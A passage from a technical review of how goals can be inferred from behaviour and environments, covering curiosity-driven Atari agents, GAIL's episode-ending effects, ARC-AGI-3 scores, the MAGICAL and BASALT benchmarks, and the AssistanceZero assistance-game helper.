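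Consider a grid five squares wide and four squares high. A visitor enters at the middle of the bottom row and wants to reach room A, B or C, at the left, middle and right of the top row. Walking straight up the middle is the best route to B, but it is also the start of a best route to A or C, since a visitor can turn left or right at the top without losing any time. The worst case distinctiveness is therefore 3. Walls on both sides of the middle column reduce it if the designer adds them from the top down:

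| Rows with walls beside the middle column | Worst case distinctiveness |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Top row | 2 |
| Top two rows | 1 |
| Top three rows | 0 |

With all these walls in place, the first step reveals the goal, since visitors go left for A, up for B or right for C. The shortest route to each room stays the same length. A badly placed wall can make the goal harder to infer. For example, a single wall directly above the entrance lengthens the route to B from three steps to five and raises the worst case distinctiveness to 4, because visitors to A and B can now both step left and walk all the way up before their routes diverge.

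The measure counts how long several goals remain possible, but some may already be much more likely than others. Suppose a visitor chooses at random between equally good moves. In the grid without walls, someone going to A steps up rather than left half the time, while someone going to B always steps up. If the three rooms are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 50% after one step up, 67% after two and 80% after three, although the other two rooms are still possible.

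### Fixed goals, known features and a choice of environments

Combining evidence from several environments makes sense only if the actor has the same goal in all of them. Behaviour in two environments can contradict this assumption, because two arbitrary policies on the 10-by-10 grid usually have no reward in common. In a single environment, some reward always fits the noisy actor's policy. An observer who finds no common reward knows that an assumption is wrong, but not which one. The goal may have changed, the actor may have misunderstood the new environment, or the model of its mistakes may be inaccurate.

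Adding details to the state can sometimes allow one fixed reward to explain behaviour in several environments. For example, if someone drinks coffee at work and tea at home, a reward that depends on the place can fit both habits. However, that reward doesn't indicate what the person would like to drink on a train. Rewards that depend more on the particular environment are less useful in a new one.

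The observer also has to know which features matter. Both Larian and colleagues and Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues gave every combination of state and action its own weight, so they didn't have to choose features by hand. This works because all their mazes have the same 49 squares. The reward for a particular square transfers to another arrangement of walls, but not to a building with different rooms.

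Choosing environments is practical when changing them is easier than getting demonstrations. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled person for every demonstration. When the observer can't change the environment, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one actor in an environment that changes by itself, such as a financial market.

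In either case, the actor has to understand the new dynamics. Someone in a new kitchen may open several wrong drawers before finding a spoon, and an observer who assumes each drawer was a deliberate choice will draw the wrong conclusions. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who behave suboptimally, but with an additional error proportional to the shortfall.

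## Experiments with agents that are never told the goal

The methods described so far all learn from somebody's behaviour. To find out how much can be learned about the goal from the environment alone, researchers can put an agent in a game without demonstrations or access to the score, train it on some other reward, and then check how many points it earned. A high score suggests that the game's rules lead a player towards the goal its designers intended.

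### Playing Atari games out of curiosity

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. While the agent played, a neural network learned to predict the result of each action. The agent's only reward was the network's error:

reward = (predicted next observation − actual next observation)²

An agent with this reward seeks out situations where it can't yet predict what will happen. As the network's predictions improve, the reward in familiar situations shrinks, so the agent moves on to unfamiliar ones.

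Predicting raw screens worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details made up much of the error. The researchers had the network predict short summaries of the screens instead. In one version, another network learned these summaries by working out which action had led from one screen to the next, which favours details that the agent can influence. These agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents that used summaries from an untrained network. In some games, the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

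In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. An agent that seeks surprises therefore collects points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because designers arrange games to guide players through them.

In some games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, but it had no reason to walk along the track, which is what its score measured. Random play is also easy to beat, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that curiosity was enough to play those games well.

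### Clues from death and episode endings

Most training methods add up an agent's rewards only until the game ends. If every reward is positive, the agent has a reason to prolong the game, whatever the rewards are for. According to Burda and colleagues, a reward of +1 for every moment alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. If every reward is negative, the agent tries to end the game as fast as it can.

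The researchers therefore hid the end of the game from the training method, which then treated death as an ordinary event followed by a new start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the beginning. They earned little there because they had seen it so often that they could predict it well. The game's dynamics thus still contained a clue about the goal, even with the end-of-game signal hidden.

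Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found a similar effect in Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. They used GAIL, which rewards a learner for steps that a discriminator attributes to the expert, but left the discriminator untrained, so its output D was 1/2 for every step. A common version of GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), so every step earned log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the robot did. Without any demonstrations, the robot scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than a robot scored by copying the expert's actions through behavioural cloning.

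A constant reward teaches the robot in Hopper to stay upright, because an episode ends when the robot falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls after ten steps collects 6.6 in total, while one that never falls collects 69. Hopper's own score includes a point for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot can score about 1,000 by standing still.

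The same form of reward causes problems when the expert finishes quickly. Suppose an expert walks from a start to a midpoint and then to an exit, which ends the episode. A learner instead walks to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the exit. A discriminator trained on these two routes gives a reward of 0.69 for each step to the midpoint, 1.10 for the step to the exit and nothing for the step back. With the same discount factor, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the reward encourages the learner to take the longer route.

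Kostrikov and colleagues saw this failure in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. The arm completely failed to learn the task, even with 600 demonstrations from people using a virtual-reality headset. A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect. It suits tasks that should end quickly, but in a task like Hopper it gives the robot a reason to fall over at once.

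To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues add a state that represents "the episode is over" and let the discriminator learn a reward for it too. If experts reach that state quickly, the learner is rewarded for doing the same. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from human demonstrations. Without it, they point out, a good score is hard to credit to the learned reward, because any positive reward might have produced an equally good one.

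### The argument from Pong

In 2021 Shah and colleagues cited both experiments when they argued against using simple games for BASALT, their Minecraft competition. Researchers usually evaluated methods that learn from people by how well the methods scored in such games or in tasks like Hopper. In his newsletter, Shah, the competition's lead organiser, gave the example of Pong. A Pong player either hits the ball back or loses, so there are few reasonable goals to choose from.

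An agent that plays Pong well after being given recordings of people playing may have learned the goal from the recordings, or it may have found that returning the ball is the only way to keep the game going. Both would lead to the same high score, so we can't infer from the score which one happened, just as we can't infer from a forward step in the corridor which object the actor wants.

Some of these scores are still informative despite this argument. In Hopper, an agent given a constant reward earned only a third of the expert's score, so a method that matches the expert has learned more than how to stand up. Researchers could account for this by comparing each method with a constant reward, but Kostrikov and colleagues followed earlier work and set zero at the score of a random policy, which makes standing still look like progress towards the expert. The case against Atari games also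 varies by game, since curious agents failed to beat random play in about a quarter of them.

Another of Burda and colleagues' experiments shows that skilled play can reveal little about a player's goal. They had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in Pong. The rallies grew so long that they eventually broke the program running the game. Someone watching a few returns might have concluded that each side was trying to win, but neither was rewarded for winning points.

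An observer who guesses that Pong's designers want players to return the ball relies on the game's rules, which belong in the prior. A player who returns the ball may be trying to win the point, prolong the rally or avoid a restart, among other goals. A simple game can therefore make the designers' goal easy to guess even though a player's behaviour does little to identify that player's own goal.

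#### Could someone change Pong instead?

A reader of the newsletter objected that researchers could change the game. They could remove the penalty for missing the ball and ask players to lose on purpose, or ask Breakout players to break only certain bricks. The reader also considered a version of Breakout in which breaking a brick of the wrong colour kills the player, but noticed that dying would again reveal the goal.

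A small game can allow many goals, as the objection says. With only 20 bricks, a player could try to leave any of over a million different sets standing. If the game treats all these sets alike, a learner has to find out from the player which one is right. Such a game would have high environment richness, and a program could score it automatically.

To make this change, researchers would have to hide the score and also ensure that missing the ball doesn't restart the game or lead anywhere less interesting, because Burda and colleagues' agents avoided death even when the training method ignored it. The goals would also be artificial. Few people would care which bricks remain unless a researcher asked them to, whereas Minecraft players choose to build houses and look for caves. A modified Breakout could test whether a method can tell many goals apart, but researchers would learn less from it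 about the goals people choose for themselves. The objection also doesn't change the original point that a high score in ordinary Pong doesn't show that a method learned from people.

### Games with no stated objective

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which finding the goal is part of the task. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, though many games offer only some of these options. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. AI models receive the instruction "Your goal is to win", with no explanation of what counts as winning.

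The designers exclude words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. They allow knowledge that nearly everyone has, for instance that objects persist and collide, or that some objects seem to pursue goals. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the 110 private ones are for testing.

Every game has several levels, starting with a tutorial that is deliberately easy so that a player can discover how the game works without instructions. Reaching the unstated goal ends the level, which confirms that the player has done something right, but several goals may still fit what the player did. If a player finishes the tutorial by moving a piece to a green square in the top corner, the goal could be to reach the green square or to reach the corner. A later level with the green square elsewhere would distinguish these goals, just as a second environment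 can shrink the feasible reward set.

The designers also check that players can't win by luck. Their software plays each game at random for up to a million steps, and it must not solve any level after the tutorial. The designers aim to keep the chance of solving a level through random play to at most 1 in 10,000 per attempt, although tutorials can be easier. In one game, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level.

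These checks rule out accidental success, but they don't measure how strongly a game hints at its goal. Burda and colleagues' agents beat random play in most Atari games without knowing the goal, and a curious agent might beat it here too. The benchmark also needs hints about the goal, because the designers keep a game only if at least two of the ten people who try it complete every level on their first encounter with it. If fewer succeed, the designers watch recordings to find out where people got stuck, then revise the game.

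#### Scoring

For each completed level, the score compares the model with a typical person among those who completed it:

level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Testers stop the model when it reaches five times the person's count. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but a separate cap limits the score for the whole game to 100%.

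Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first level, the tutorial, and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or 6.7%. An overall score below 1% therefore means that a model did poorly even on many tutorials.

To score well, a model has to find the goal, learn the dynamics, plan a route and remember what it has learned, so a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong.

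### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and The Decoder reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November.

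| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Two other leading models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were close behind with scores of 99.09% and 97.72%. Some smaller models released that autumn scored below 6%. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It often wrote down a game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

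Memory explains much of the difference between Astra's two scores. At the same "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A low score may therefore mean that a model worked out something about the goal and then forgot it.

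*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting models look back at any earlier image of the game. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games in this set-up, compared with 40.68% in the official one. In one game, the model had to discover that black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and that it could win by covering all the yellow targets.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every user but rejects set-ups made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such set-ups can build in people's knowledge of particular games. One raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The scores in the table avoid part of this problem because they come from private games.

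People don't find the goals easily either. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people completed each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How people and models guess the goals

Scores don't show when a player worked out the goal, so Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud as they played the 25 public games. They told players that the goal was unknown and asked them to infer it by experimenting. They compared 144 completed games from 64 people with public records of language models playing, including 119 successful games by models with special set-ups such as VISTA.

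Some players guessed a goal from its appearance. In one game, a participant identified a green end point as the goal before the 14th action, then reached it on the 23rd. The designers had excluded colour conventions, but the end of a path still looks like a destination.

People borrowed ideas from other games they knew in 26% of their games, and models did so in 22%. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another drew on the puzzle Lights Out.

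The researchers recorded 57 occasions when the goal stayed unclear to people for a while, and 83 when it stayed unclear to models. Models had at least one candidate goal on 79 of the 83 occasions (95%), compared with 36 of 57 (63%) for people. In one game, a model considered aligning a shape with a target and fitting it into a template as possible goals, then used the game's responses to find the winning condition.

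When people acted to gather information, they explored without a hypothesis 41% of the time, compared with 11% for models. Both groups tested specific hypotheses about half the time. Models more often combined several kinds of investigation.

The study found 593 wrong conclusions about game rules in the models' records and only 15 in people's. Part of this difference may arise because models write down explicit claims that researchers can check, while people leave many thoughts unspoken. Each group corrected roughly three-quarters of its errors.

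The study covers only successful games, so it can't show how often people or models fail to find a goal. A language model also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked samples and found few errors. Even after recognising all the main rules of a level, people took another 95 actions on average to finish it, and models took 49.

### Goals that a designer made discoverable

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can find a goal that a designer made discoverable, and then reach it efficiently. This substantial ability lets a model work in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, as long as there are enough clues and the model can tell when it has succeeded. Models went from having almost none of this ability to a perfect score in eight months.

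Inferring what a particular person wants can be harder because the environment may fit many goals equally well. Suppose someone playing the mirror game wants to arrange the black pieces in a ring and doesn't care about the yellow targets. A model that has mastered the game might try to help by covering the targets. That would end the level, confirming the model's guess about the designer's goal but ruining the player's plan. To avoid this, the model would have to learn from the player's moves or words that they want something else. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this ability, because each level has the same winning condition for everyone.

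## Benchmarks in which the goal must be learned from people

Researchers usually test a robot that learns from demonstrations in the same setting where they recorded the demonstrations, so the robot can do well by repeating the movements. Testing it in a different setting shows more about what it has learned. For example, someone might show a robot how to push a red square block into a corner and then give it a yellow round one. A robot that has learned to bring blocks to the corner will push the new block there. One that has learned to push red things may do nothing, and one that has memorised the movements may miss the block.

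### MAGICAL: altered scenes

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a set of tests from changes like these. MAGICAL is a flat simulated world where a robot with a gripper pushes blocks of four shapes and four colours. Some tasks also have goal regions, which are coloured rectangles that the robot can drive over. The eight tasks are:

- push a block from one corner to the opposite one
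- drive into a goal region
- push every block that matches the goal region's colour into it
- arrange all the blocks in a line
- find a duplicate of the block in the goal region and push it in
- remove the one block whose colour doesn't match its region
- sort the blocks by colour
- sort the blocks by shape

The researchers recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, all from the same starting arrangement, and gave each learner ten of them. They scored the learner from 0 (no better than doing nothing) to 1 (perfect) in the original scene and in altered ones. All attempts at a task last equally long, so the end of an episode can't reveal the goal as it did in Hopper.

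The benchmark uses scenes in which a person could infer the goal from a few demonstrations, and excludes changes that would make the goal unclear. In the corner task, the block always starts near the bottom right and has to go to the top left. If it started elsewhere, the top left corner might not be on the far side of the workspace from the block, and the demonstrations don't show which of the two the demonstrator wanted.

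They tested two imitation methods, behavioural cloning and GAIL. The table shows average scores over the tasks to which each change applies.

| Scene | What changes | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jitter | Positions and angles, slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Shape | Shapes of the blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
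| Colour | Colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Layout | All positions, completely | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CountPlus | Number of blocks, and their shapes, colours and positions | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All | Everything that applies to the task | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The values in the last row are higher than those in the row above because they include the corner task and the task of driving into a region, the two tasks where both methods coped best with change. Most learners depended heavily on position. In the task of removing the mismatched block, they drove a similar forward arc wherever they started. A new colour made some learners freeze or drive the wrong way.

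Changing only the camera had a large effect on what GAIL learned in the task of driving into a region. It scored 1.00 in the original scene with either camera, so a test there alone would have missed the effect. With a camera that followed the robot, it scored 0.71 for a new layout and 0.40 for a new colour. With a fixed camera, it scored 0.08 for a new layout and 0.95 for a new colour. The robot with the moving camera tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which also works when the region is somewhere else.

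Behavioural cloning's score for new colours fell from 0.39 to 0.30 when one network was trained on all eight tasks, perhaps because the network used colour to tell the tasks apart instead of learning that colour often doesn't matter.

A low score on MAGICAL can mean that the learner has the wrong goal, has no goal, or lacks the skill to reach it. Behavioural cloning and GAIL learn behaviour without producing a usable reward function. Toyer and colleagues also tried a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, but it scored about zero on seven of the eight tasks even in the original scene, probably because its features were poor. The results are good evidence that behavioural cloning and GAIL don't carry a goal over to new scenes, but weak evidence about IRL. Toyer and colleagues mention that 14-month-old infants can imitate an action they have seen even when the objects differ in colour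 or shape, or the room looks different.

### BASALT: Minecraft tasks without a reward function

MAGICAL's designers could write a formula to score every task. For BASALT, Shah and colleagues wanted tasks where this would be very hard, in a world that gives less away about the goal than many Atari games do. They set four tasks in Minecraft:

- **FindCave:** find a natural cave.
- **MakeWaterfall:** make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view at the moment it ends the attempt counts as the picture.
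- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a new house in the style of the village, again without harming it.

The teams building the agents received a short English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. They could use any method, including hand-written rules, but weren't allowed to extract hidden information from the game. Finalists could also use up to ten hours of feedback from people while the organisers retrained their agents.

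#### Rating agents by comparison

Human judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same Minecraft world, and chose the better one. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking game players. TrueSkill estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. It raises the skill estimate after a win and lowers it after a loss, making larger changes when the result is surprising or the agent is new.

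The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

score = (agent's rating − average rating) / max(standard deviation of the ratings, 1)

An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks. The 1 in the formula keeps tiny differences from deciding the competition. If all the agents did about equally badly on a task and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by 0.1 would make every difference ten times as large. Scores are relative to the group, so scores from different years can't be compared.

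#### The 2021 competition

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*).

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Organisers' behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
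| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

The KAIROS team combined learning with hand-written rules. It trained one network to recognise things such as caves, animals and water, using about 82,000 labelled images, and another to steer the agent, using the demonstrations. A hand-written program switched between the steps of each task and carried out those that the team couldn't train a network to do. In FindCave, for instance, the program ended the attempt whenever the first network assigned a high probability to the agent being in a cave.

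The obsidian team used IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns the value of actions from demonstrations. The team applied nearly the same program to every task, with demonstrations as the only human input. The network had a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall and end the attempt instead of wandering off.

The team NotYourRL tried to learn a reward function from comparisons between video clips. It ran short of time, so it replaced human judgements with simple rules that ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The learned reward predicted more than 80% of these preferences, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart without knowing much about the task. It submitted an agent trained only to imitate.

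Without the waterfall task, KAIROS would have averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. Shah and colleagues think repeating the evaluation might have changed the order of the top three. Even the best agents were much worse than people at finding caves, and no team made much progress on building houses.

#### The 2022 competition

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 63 teams took part in the second competition. Teams could start from VPT, a large network that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so their agents could already move around. This time the judges also rated two expert human players, without being told which videos showed people.

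| Player | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts and trained detectors | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying similar moments | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Imitation with some hand-coding | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
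| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp, the winner, noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. It used VPT for walking and trained detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops on about 26,000 images. Much of the rest was hand-written, including fixed sequences of actions for building a house's pillars, walls and doors. GoUp scored 1.05 more than the baseline but 1.44 less than the weaker of the two human players.

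UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different or after 128 steps. The agent did better than GoUp's at finding caves, but not at the other tasks.

Two teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, tried to learn a reward from people's preferences. They won research prizes, but their scores of −0.36 and −0.38 were slightly below the baseline. Reinforcement learning was hard to get working with a network as large as VPT, so these scores aren't strong evidence against learning rewards.

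#### The 2023 dataset

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, released 361 hours of demonstrations together with the judgements from the 2022 competition.

| Task | Demonstration videos | Average length | Player ended the attempt | Comparisons | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 60 s | 93% | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 84 s | 98% | 682 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 119 s | 95% | 914 | 44% |
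| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 391 s | 92% | 731 | 44% |

The dataset counts a demonstration as successful if the player chose to end it, rather than dying or running out of time, so a demonstration can count as successful even if the pen is poor.

The comparisons come from 65 online workers, who also explained their choices and answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. No program beat the human players on any of these questions. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but was much worse at choosing a good place and taking a good picture. In FindCave, it searched in sensible areas but often failed to find the cave, which suggests that its cave detector was its main weakness. The two human players had helped write the dataset paper, so they probably knew the tasks better than most players.

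### Were hand-written rules enough?

When the organisers announced BASALT in 2021, one critic objected that hand-written rules might solve simple tasks such as MakeWaterfall. Another thought the competition would be more interesting if the designers didn't know the tasks in advance. An organiser replied that designers of real systems do know the task. The organiser also argued that if goals are as hard to specify as many AI safety researchers believe, people should fail to specify the goals of these tasks even when they are free to try. The organiser admitted that rules might be enough, but predicted that writing good enough ones would take more work than building a system that learns from demonstrations.

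The critic was right that rules would be competitive. Teams that relied heavily on them won both competitions, and both winners got their highest score in MakeWaterfall. But rules weren't enough to match people. GoUp's waterfalls illustrate the problem, because a rule for pouring water from a bucket on a mountain is much easier to write than a rule for a beautiful view. Both winners also needed learned networks to see and to move around. Nobody measured how much work the rules took, so that part of the prediction remains untested. The results are from 2021 and 2022, so they don't show how well agents built in 2026 would do.

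A good BASALT score doesn't show that an agent inferred the goal from behaviour. The KAIROS and GoUp teams read the task descriptions, worked out the necessary steps and wrote them into their programs. An agent exploring the open world by itself couldn't discover the goal, but its designers could read it in the description. Learning the goal from the videos alone would be harder because, if every demonstrator builds a pen next to a house, the location may be part of the task or just convenient. The obsidian team came closer to learning from behaviour, since it used nearly the same program for every task, but its agent could imitate the demonstrators without inferring their goal.

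### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a helper act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The helper has to learn the goal while it is helping. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, at first under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players try to maximise as

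expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s, a_person, a_helper; θ)

where the sum runs over the time steps t, and θ describes the goal. The person's actions can depend on θ. The helper's can depend only on what it has seen so far.

This gives the helper a reason to wait when it is unsure. Suppose someone is about to build a tower that is equally likely to be red or blue. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong block scores −1, so guessing the colour is worth 0 on average. If the person's next block will reveal the colour, then with γ = 0.9, waiting one turn and placing a correct block is worth 0.9. If both towers need the same stone base, the helper can start building the base straight away. Toyer and colleagues point out that an imitation learner can't ask the demonstrator what an ambiguous demonstration meant.

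*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates assistance games with a task in which a person wants to build one of two Tetris shapes. Most of the choices that matter are between placing a block at the side and placing it on top. The robot updates the probability of each shape after every move the person makes. The size of the update depends on the person's whole policy, which determines how likely the move was under each goal.

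Suppose shape A must start with a side block, while shape B can start with a side block or a top block, and the robot considers the shapes equally likely. If people who want B choose their first block at random, a side block raises the probability of A to 67%. If they always start with a top block to make their goal clear, a side block raises it to 100%. People can help the robot by choosing informative moves, but only if the robot expects them to.

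### AssistanceZero: helping to build a house

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used small grids and about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues created a Minecraft building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a blueprint that the helper can't see. Each action scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and -1 if it takes it further away. The blueprints are based on houses that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

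#### Representing the uncertainty

No computer could apply Bayes' rule to a list of 10^400 houses, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network. Its input is everything the two players have done so far, and its output is 11,000 probabilities, one for each of the ten block types (including air) at every position. If the network gives oak a probability of 70% at an empty position, placing oak there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40%, it would be worth −0.2, so the helper should leave the position empty for now.

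Separate probabilities for each position can't represent that all the walls will be made of the same material when that material is unknown. But the network recalculates the probabilities after every action, so when the person places one oak block in a wall, the network can raise the probability of oak in the rest of the wall.

During training, the helper plays many games with a simulated person. The researchers know the blueprint in each game, so they can train the network to predict it. They also train the network to predict the person's next action.

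#### Planning under uncertainty

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning, but the helper knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are right. It uses the network's predictions for both:

1. Choose a promising action for the helper, with some preference for actions that the search has rarely tried.
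2. Draw an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the resulting state and average the reward over the predicted goals.
4. Update the predictions to take account of both actions, and continue from there. On reaching a situation that is new to the search, use the network's estimate of future reward.

After many repetitions, the helper favours the action the search has tried most often. Because the predictions change after each imagined action, the search can account for what the helper would learn by waiting.

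A comparison helper trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn to predict and to act at the same time. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, the best PPO helper built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero's built 27% and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, AssistanceZero's helper did just as well without searching during the game, so the search was useful mainly for training.

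#### Modelling the person

To train the helper, the researchers needed a realistic simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with the recordings. The prediction error in the table is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives people's actual actions a higher probability.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built in 3 minutes | House built in 10 minutes |
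|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | | 25% | 80% |

The noisily rational model, which much of IRL relies on, built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The pure imitation model predicted them best, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. The researchers therefore trained the final helper with a model that combines imitation and planning. Helpers trained with the purely reward-based models did worst overall when paired with other models of people.

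#### Results with human players

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a network trained to imitate an expert helper. The order varied between participants because people get faster with practice. None of the helpers could see the blueprint.

| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness (1 to 5) |
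|---|---|
| Expert human | 4.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Imitation of an expert | 1.7 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the helper had built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the helper broke the rest. The imitation network was trained on only nine sessions with an expert helper, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with more data.

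AssistanceZero infers the goal entirely from behaviour, without receiving instructions or seeing its reward during a game. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, finishing a level confirms that a player has done something right. AssistanceZero does have a strong prior, because it has trained on houses and the person is always building one. Someone who wanted to build a maze would probably get much less help. The participants also followed a fixed blueprint, so the study doesn't show how well it would help people who change their minds.

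Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, but haven't tried it. One language model would play a person with a task in mind, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. In a programming version, the goal would be a set of tests for the code to pass, some of them hidden even from the simulated person. The assistant would learn part of the goal from the first message and have to infer the rest from later messages or ask about it.

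## Experiments on how people infer goals

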